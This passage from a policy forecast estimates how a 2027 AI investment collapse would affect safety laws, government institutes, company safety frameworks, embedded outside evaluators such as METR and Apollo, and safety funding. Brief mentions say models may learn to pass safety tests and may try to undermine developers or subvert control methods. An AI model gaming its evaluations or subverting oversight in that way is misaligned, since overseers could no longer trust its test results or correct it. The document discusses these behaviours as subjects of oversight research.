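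A collapse would affect both bodies mainly through budget cuts, but also through their access to models, which depends on developers agreeing to testing. A developer that had just laid off half its staff might stop answering their questions, which could leave even a well-funded body with little to test. A crash would help them recruit, though. Neither can match the salaries of a booming AI industry, so they could hire much better people once that industry was cutting jobs.

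### Early access and the June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

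The framework rests on an executive order, which a president can withdraw in a day. Trump did this with President Biden's order on reporting large training runs, the closest past case. The export controls, by contrast, rest on a 2018 statute with no end date. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, also has far more money than CAISI. It had $235 million in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Senate's bill for 2027 would give it $414.2 million, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

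Early access could weaken quickly after a collapse. A company close to bankruptcy would argue that it couldn't survive a 30-day wait, and officials could grant it a waiver as a covert bailout. Security officials would be the main opponents, because a desperate company might also sell access to customers it would once have refused. They could still use export controls, but those can block a model without anyone having tested it properly.

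### Bills that have not passed

According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each of the three major proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise tests and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

| Proposal | Main feature | Weakness in a crash |
|---|---|---|
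| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Easy to pass as a gesture that changes little |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Companies can blame it for delaying their recovery |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models cause without the developer intending it | Most measures start after 18 months, so a crash could come first |

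None of the three bills has a budget yet. All three expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

One of these proposals, or a close successor, has perhaps a 35% chance of becoming law within three years without a collapse and a 30% chance after one. The second figure is lower mainly because of the privacy bill that ran out of time in 2002. The gap is small because a collapse could also lead Congress to create a new technology regulator, which might take over some of the safety duties. An AI accident before the collapse would raise both estimates by 15 points or more.

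### International bodies

No treaty protects any of the main international efforts on AI safety, and most of them cost very little:

| Body | Basis and money | Defenders | Likely effect of a collapse | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host government invites and pays | Hosts, and companies with deals to announce | Hosts talk more about investment | The loss of "safety" from the summits' name after Seoul |
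| Network of national AI institutes | An agreement from 2024; members pay their own staff | The British institute, which coordinates it | Members cut travel and joint tests | Europe's understaffed privacy authorities |
| International AI Safety Report | A mandate from the Bletchley summit; Britain hosts the secretariat | Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 governments | British budget cuts | The UN climate panel, which governments kept funding after 2008 |
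| US–China dialogue | An understanding between presidents; ordinary diplomatic budgets | The two presidents | Each side blames the other for the crash | Talks in Geneva in May 2024, which met once |

The US–China dialogue is the most fragile. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed on regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included it, according to Voice of America. Without a written text, either side can easily disregard the agreement.

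The safety report could survive in another form. The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, which could absorb the work if Britain stopped paying. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, have also proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The American government opposes international regulation of this kind.

A crash can also strengthen international institutions. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries replaced a small forum of financial regulators with the larger Financial Stability Board. But the board dealt with the kind of damage the financial crisis had just caused, so after an AI collapse, governments would be more likely to cooperate on data-centre debt than on dangerous models.

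### Would governments relax the rules or tighten them?

Governments that wanted to revive investment could start relaxing rules almost at once, because a regulator can stop opening cases and a minister can postpone a deadline. Stricter rules usually need a new law, and Congress took more than two years after the dot-com peak to pass one. Companies would therefore probably get relief before they faced stricter rules.

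Relaxing safety rules would do very little to revive investment. If ten developers each spent $50 million a year on compliance, the total would be $500 million, or about 0.1% of the $535 billion a year that AI spending might still total after a 30% fall. Limits on building data centres cost far more, and seemed to be what frightened investors in November 2026. A well-advised government would relax those limits first and could leave the safety laws alone.

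Politicians sometimes want to show support for an industry, and a safety rule is easy to sacrifice because few voters would notice. Rules that delay a release are the most vulnerable, because companies can point to lost sales. Requirements to publish a plan or report an incident cost companies less and give opponents less to complain about.

Pressure to tighten safety rules would be strongest where voters blamed AI companies and the companies had few local employees, which describes much of Europe better than California. Overall, existing safety rules seem somewhat more likely to be relaxed than tightened, mainly through weak enforcement.

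### Estimates for three years after a collapse

The estimates below are judgements informed by the past cases, and differences of less than five points mean little. Each estimate is for 2030 and assumes a collapse in 2027, with the estimate for no collapse in brackets. Both account for a new American president in 2029.

A body counts as hollowed out if it has lost at least half its staff or half its inflation-adjusted budget, or has stopped doing its main job. A law counts as hollowed out if authorities have suspended its main duties or have barely enforced them for a year. Each row adds up to 100%.

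| Institution | Maintenance | Succession | Termination | Hollowing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 62% (72%) | 8% (8%) | 2% (1%) | 28% (19%) |
| California's SB 53 | 66% (70%) | 14% (17%) | 6% (5%) | 14% (8%) |
| New York's RAISE Act | 62% (67%) | 14% (17%) | 7% (6%) | 17% (10%) |
| CAISI | 45% (55%) | 22% (25%) | 8% (5%) | 25% (15%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 62% (72%) | 15% (15%) | 5% (3%) | 18% (10%) |
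| US early access to models | 30% (35%) | 25% (30%) | 20% (15%) | 25% (20%) |
| AI summits | 35% (40%) | 15% (17%) | 12% (8%) | 38% (35%) |
| Network of AI institutes | 45% (52%) | 15% (16%) | 10% (7%) | 30% (25%) |
| International AI Safety Report | 55% (62%) | 20% (22%) | 12% (8%) | 13% (8%) |
| US–China dialogue | 25% (30%) | 15% (15%) | 35% (30%) | 25% (25%) |

The EU is very unlikely to repeal its duties on AI models, because the Commission would have to propose the repeal and both Parliament and ministers would have to agree. It is much more likely to keep the duties but lose the capacity to enforce them, because the enforcement team is already small and a collapse in 2027 would come just as governments settled the next long-term budget.

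Succession for the two state laws means replacement by a stricter state law or a federal law with similar duties. Termination would most likely come from a federal override or a court ruling. New York's figures are slightly worse because its office is new and companies will have had less time to build procedures around it.

CAISI's baseline starts from the rate for American agencies without a statute, about 5% a year, which gives a 14% chance of ending within three years. The proposals for a new regulator in the same department and the arrival of a new president roughly double that, to 30%, and most of it is succession. The figure after a collapse also depends on the cause. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the cause is a failure of financing, a 30% chance that it is disappointment with AI, and a 10% chance that it is an accident or a new rule. If CAISI's chances of maintenance in those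 cases are 50%, 32% and 55%, the average is

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.45

The British institute's baseline is close to the roughly 17% that a 6% yearly risk of ending would give over three years. A collapse adds eight points to its chance of hollowing out, because a government can cut a budget more easily than it can explain a closure. Early access to models has a poor baseline because it depends on an order that the next president may not want, so a crash makes less difference. The summits' figures are low because they count as maintained only if they keep doing serious work on safety, and they had lost some of that by 2025.

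Certain events would change these numbers. The changes below are in percentage points and apply to the chance of maintenance after a collapse:

| Institution | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| EU model duties | The 2028 budget pays for 100 permanent safety staff (+10) | The Commission proposes to delay the duties (−20) |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Courts reject a federal challenge (+8) | Congress overrides state laws (−40) |
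| CAISI | Obernolte's bill becomes law (+12) | Its 2027 budget stays near $11 million (−8) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Parliament gives it a statute (+10) | A leading developer refuses it access (−15) |
| US early access to models | Congress makes access compulsory (+25) | The president exempts a struggling company (−15) |
| AI summits | A host reviews whether companies kept their Seoul promises (+10) | A host drops safety from the agenda (−15) |
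| Network of AI institutes | Members keep publishing joint tests (+8) | The United States leaves (−15) |
| International AI Safety Report | Several governments share the cost (+12) | Britain stops hosting the secretariat (−25) |
| US–China dialogue | A second meeting produces a written text (+15) | A serious dispute over Taiwan or chips (−15) |

These risks are connected because Britain pays for the AI Security Institute, coordinates the network and hosts the report's secretariat. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that none of the three was maintained would be 0.38 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 9%. The real chance is higher, because a single British budget could damage all three.

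## Forecast for company commitments, outside evaluators and safety funding

Company commitments, outside evaluations and donor-funded research are less protected in a collapse than statutes, because a company can drop a promise and a donor can stop a grant without a legislative vote.

### What technology companies cut in 2022 and 2023

The downturn of 2022 and 2023 provides the best evidence of how technology companies treat safety work when they need to save money. Companies cut nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and more than 101,000 in the first months of 2023, according to PYMNTS. Those jobs included many on the teams that dealt with misinformation, extremism and the ethics of AI. Duffy's *‘It’s an especially bad time’* recounts that companies had built up many of these teams after the 2016 American election, when they were under heavy criticism.

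| Company | Team | Cut to the team | Cut to the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics and society | From 30 people to 7, then to none | About 5% |
| Google | Jigsaw, which works on misinformation and censorship | At least a third | About 6% |
| Twitter, November 2022 | Trust and safety | 15% | About half |
| Twitter, by May 2023 | Trust and safety engineers | 80% | About 80% |
| Meta | Trust and safety | Unknown, but reportedly severe | About a quarter (21,000 jobs) |

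Microsoft's case looks the worst. It laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product developers apply the company's AI principles. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that a vice-president had told team members their jobs were safe. But *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reports that Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said its total spending on such work was rising. Microsoft was also investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time, so a lack of money can't fully explain why it laid off seven people.

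Raw Story's *Fact checking on social media is becoming a thing of the past* reports that in November 2022 Twitter laid off all but one member of its ethical AI team but only 15% of its trust and safety department. The company as a whole lost a much larger share of its staff. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported another round of layoffs in January. By May 2023 the number of trust and safety engineers had fallen from 279 to 55, according to Australia's online safety regulator, a cut about proportional to that for all staff. Elon Musk had just bought Twitter when the layoffs began and wanted less moderation anyway, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of financial pressure alone.

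Meta's layoffs had an "outsized effect" on trust and safety, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. At least six current and former employees gave similar warnings in The Spokesman-Review's *As Meta keeps cutting jobs, some warn misinformation could surge*.

Small advisory teams seem to have been the easiest to eliminate, while large departments that did daily work shrank but survived. But the evidence is biased, because journalists write about ethics teams that disappear and not about those that keep all their staff.

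Safety staff at AI developers have some advantages over those teams. Customers don't want an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems, so research on controlling agents also helps sales. But in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. It had announced the team ten months earlier, and investors were putting a lot of money into the company at the time. After a collapse, developers would probably keep the staff who test and monitor products and make deeper cuts to long-term research.

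### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. METR promoted the idea in 2023 and by February 2025 listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

Companies have loosened some of these plans during the boom. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. It also began publishing regular risk reports. Google DeepMind instead expanded its plan in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its list of dangers.

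Because of OpenAI's exception, one developer's financial trouble in a crash could weaken safety at developers that still had plenty of money. If a developer close to bankruptcy released a dangerous model without proper safeguards because it needed the revenue, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards without breaking its framework, and other companies would be under pressure to follow.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

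On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Vice-President Vance presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was nevertheless considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

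The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies then accepted:

- **By 31 December 2026** they will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027** they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

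Nothing sets a date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring one in December and giving it very little to do. Dot-com-era advertising companies also had a code that required audits, but nobody seems to have carried them out.

Auditors also need agreed standards, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young to supply them. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developers, and a model that does well on the usual tests may simply have learned to pass them. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Until those standards exist, auditors will find it hard to fail a company, and a company short of cash will have a strong reason to pick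 a lenient auditor.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

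Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a model. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a probability. If the probabilities it gave to the N words that really came next were p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

For a text of two words to which the model gave probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the result is the square root of 4 × 16, or 8. That is as uncertain as a blind choice between eight words. A lower number means better prediction. (Models really predict word fragments, but the calculation is the same.)

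Perplexity takes little effort to measure and is hard to dispute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. After the initial training, developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. A limit on perplexity would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make a model much more dangerous without changing its score.

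A crash would make such a limit easier to sign, since a company that can't afford to reach it gives up nothing by signing. For the same reason, the limit would matter less until investment recovered, and by then some of the companies that signed might have new owners.

### Who could make companies keep these promises?

| Commitment | Outside enforcer |
|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Partial: American state laws and the EU AI Act turn some promises into duties, but developers still write the plans |
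| White House Accord | None, though the White House can put pressure on the companies |
| OpenAI's capability limits | None, since no other developer has agreed to them |
| Access for outside evaluators | None beyond whatever a contract provides, and only until it ends |

Shareholders may also come to enforce company commitments. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors can sue if it misleads them about something that matters to the share price. If it told them that outside evaluators were checking its models, then quietly shut the evaluators out, a fall in the shares would give them a reason to sue. This does more to keep the company's statements true than to protect the evaluators' access, since a company that openly announced it was ending that access would probably be safe from such a lawsuit.

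### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

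METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's work or redact any part of it, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has now given up the veto, but it can still require some redactions.

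Those redactions can be large. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, since details of training can help competitors, but readers can't check METR's conclusion without that evidence.

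Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives. The last point matters most in a crash. If Anthropic were in trouble, it could dismiss METR when oversight was most needed, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

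METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, and it could say so publicly if the company dismissed it, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. Such a disclosure would embarrass Anthropic in 2026, but it might be less embarrassing in a year when every AI company was laying people off and few journalists were covering evaluators.

### OpenAI's four assessors

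Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets only the access its task requires.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may also test its monitoring systems. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has the most ambitious job, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to test whether models try to subvert the methods used to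 control them.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's main protection is its right to describe these limits in public. It used that right in December, when it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

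The short contracts are a bigger weakness than the redactions. If the work started when OpenAI announced it, Transluce will finish around the end of 2026 and Apollo in the spring of 2027. If AI investment collapsed later that year, OpenAI could end the outside evaluations just by not signing new agreements, and the press rarely covers a decision not to renew a pilot.

### Who pays the evaluators?

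METR takes no money from AI companies, and its donation page, *Why donate?*, says it can't accept gifts from their employees either. This is stricter than an earlier policy, described by its founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, which allowed some employees to give. METR does use the companies' models for free, so its costs could rise if a developer ended that free access.

METR could probably get through most of a three-year slump without finding a new donor. It received about $17 million through a single philanthropic project in 2024, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In late 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work in the following year, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It then raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would last almost five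 years at the late-2025 target of $15 million a year. METR has grown since then and has to compete with AI companies' salaries, so two to three years is more realistic. Some donors might also fail to pay what they committed.

METR's donors are less independent of AI than its rules suggest. It refuses money from Anthropic's staff, but it can't stop its donors from owning AI shares. Its donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round, and people from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024.

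Commercial assessors could lose their independence in a collapse. Goodfire depends on venture capital, which would become scarce. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI resembles ordinary contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. In a slump it might have to accept a buyer, and if that buyer were a developer, Goodfire would no longer be an outside assessor. Auditors paid by their clients also have a conflict of interest, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron, and the conflict gets worse when clients are hard to find.

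### Where safety money comes from

Three groups of donors matter most for the next few years, and all of them own a lot of AI shares.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the largest established donor, and its grants have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have had years to diversify out of Facebook shares, but Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

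In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which it can't easily sell to pay for grants because the company isn't yet listed.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matched some of its early employees' donations of shares. Its listing makes their shares easy to sell, but insiders usually have to wait about six months after a share offering. If that wait applies here, a crash before May 2027 would come before most insiders could sell any shares.

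Nobody publishes a full account of who pays for outside safety work or what they own. The following figures are rough judgements about the money available for 2027:

| Source | Share of outside safety funding | Share of the source's wealth in AI shares | Part of all funding that depends on AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | 20% | 90% | 18% |
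| OpenAI Foundation | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Other private donors | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| Governments | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 55% |

If AI shares make up 55% of the wealth behind safety funding, a 70% fall in their price would shrink that wealth by about 39% (0.55 × 0.70). The biggest uncertainty in the 55% estimate is how much Coefficient Giving's donors hold in AI shares. If AI shares are only 30% of those donors' wealth, the estimate falls to 47%, and if they are 80%, it rises to 67%.

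Safety groups could also hire more people per dollar after a crash, because researchers' salaries would fall. Barnes has written that METR's fundraising limits its hiring, especially given what AI companies pay. If budgets fell 39% and salaries fell 20%, safety groups could employ about 76% as many people as before (0.61 / 0.80).

### How quickly would a crash reach grantees?

Consider a fund worth $10 billion with 80% of its money in AI shares and the rest in assets that keep their value. If the shares fall 70%, the fund has

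$2 billion + $8 billion × 0.30 = $4.4 billion

left. A fund that pays out 5% a year, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, would have given $500 million a year before the crash. It now gives $220 million, a cut of 56%.

The cut can be gradual. Many foundations base each year's payout on their average value over three years, and many grants also run for three years. The table combines both practices, assuming that the fund stays at $4.4 billion after the crash and pays every grant in three equal instalments. Figures are rounded and in millions of dollars.

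| Year after the crash | Total payout | Owed on grants from before the crash | Left for grants made since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 407 | 333 | 73 |
| 2 | 313 | 167 | 147 |
| 3 | 220 | 0 | 220 |

In the first year, total payments fall by 19%. But the fund has $73 million for the first instalments of new grants, down from $167 million, so new applicants face the full 56% cut immediately. An established group in the middle of a three-year grant might notice nothing until the grant ran out, while somebody starting a new organisation would notice within months. New groups also seem to have suffered most when FTX collapsed.

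If the fund kept $500 million in cash, it could cover the $280 million yearly shortfall for about 21 months. That would help only if share prices recovered or grantees found other donors in that time, because spending the reserve would leave the fund smaller.

The strongest reason to expect less damage is how much new money there could be. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. A 1% stake at that value is worth $17.5 billion. After a 70% fall it would be worth $5.25 billion, and an owner who kept the 80% pledge would give away $4.2 billion. A fund of that size paying out 5% a year would provide $210 million, about twice what the whole AI safety field received in 2022. Some of the money would go to other causes, such as global health. Still, AI safety funding could fall sharply from its peak and remain well above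 its level of a few years earlier.

### AI companies' election money

The same fortunes also fund campaigns, many of them against AI rules. Spending by AI committees on the 2026 midterms comes to something like $80 million, based on White's total for crypto and AI minus Grigera Naón's figure for crypto committees, if both counts cover the same groups. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules.

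A crash could help the weaker side even if it shrank both sides' budgets. If opponents of strict rules spend $100 million and supporters spend $20 million, a 60% cut to both would leave opponents with $40 million and supporters with $8 million. The ratio would still be five to one, but the gap would narrow from $80 million to $32 million, and a candidate would face fewer opposing advertisements.

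AI companies might not cut their election spending after a collapse. $100 million is about 0.01% of the nearly $1 trillion that the industry invests in a year, and a company facing a hostile law might cut almost anything else first. The crypto industry built its biggest election fund after the crash of 2022, when regulators were suing its main donors. Meta and Google would also still have their advertising income, while safety groups' donors might have lost much of their fortunes.

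Political spending doesn't guarantee results. Fortune reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, spent at least $225 million in Texas in 2026. Voters still elected a governor who had promised to freeze data-centre construction.

### Estimates for 2030

These estimates, like those for laws and public bodies, assume a collapse in 2027 and cover outcomes in 2030, with the no-crash baseline in brackets. A commitment counts as hollowed out if companies have removed or stopped keeping its main promise. Evaluators' access counts as hollowed out if they can no longer reach their own conclusions. An organisation or team counts as hollowed out if it has lost at least half its staff or budget. Succession includes replacement by a law or by a different evaluator.

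| Commitment or organisation | Maintenance | Succession | Termination | Hollowing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developers' safety frameworks | 35% (45%) | 17% (20%) | 5% (2%) | 43% (33%) |
| Largest developers' internal safety teams | 45% (58%) | 15% (15%) | 5% (3%) | 35% (24%) |
| White House Accord | 12% (18%) | 18% (22%) | 35% (28%) | 35% (32%) |
| METR's access inside Anthropic | 35% (50%) | 15% (17%) | 25% (15%) | 25% (18%) |
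| OpenAI's embedded assessments | 20% (32%) | 22% (25%) | 33% (23%) | 25% (20%) |
| METR itself | 68% (80%) | 5% (5%) | 5% (3%) | 22% (12%) |

The accord has the worst baseline because it depends on one president, who leaves office in January 2029, and on companies that signed it partly to avoid regulation. Few developers would delete their safety frameworks, which state laws partly protect, but developers have already shown that they can easily remove individual promises.

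METR's access to Anthropic has a 33% chance of ending or becoming useless without a collapse, and a 50% chance after one. Those figures correspond to yearly risks of about one in eight and one in five. METR itself is much more likely to survive than its access is. If it lost its in-house access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could still test public models with donors' money, though it would learn far less.

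Three further estimates concern money and agreements:

| Outcome in 2030 | After a collapse | Without a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Outside safety funding is at least 25% below its 2026 level, after inflation | 45% | 12% |
| At least three leading developers follow a shared limit on capability | 8% | 12% |
| AI committees spend less on the midterms than in 2026, after inflation | 45% | 25% |

The largest effect of a crash in either table is on funding, at 33 percentage points. The effect isn't larger because Anthropic's founders and staff had barely started giving in 2026, so even much smaller fortunes could add to that year's total.

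Donors have more control over their own outcome than any other group in this forecast. If Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's founders sold enough shares before a crash to cover three years of grants, the 45% probability would fall to perhaps 25%. For evaluators, a law requiring companies to give them access would help most, and could raise the chance that both companies maintain that access by 25 percentage points or more. Longer contracts would also help. If OpenAI replaced its pilots with agreements lasting until 2030, it would have to break them to remove its assessors, who could then tell the public.
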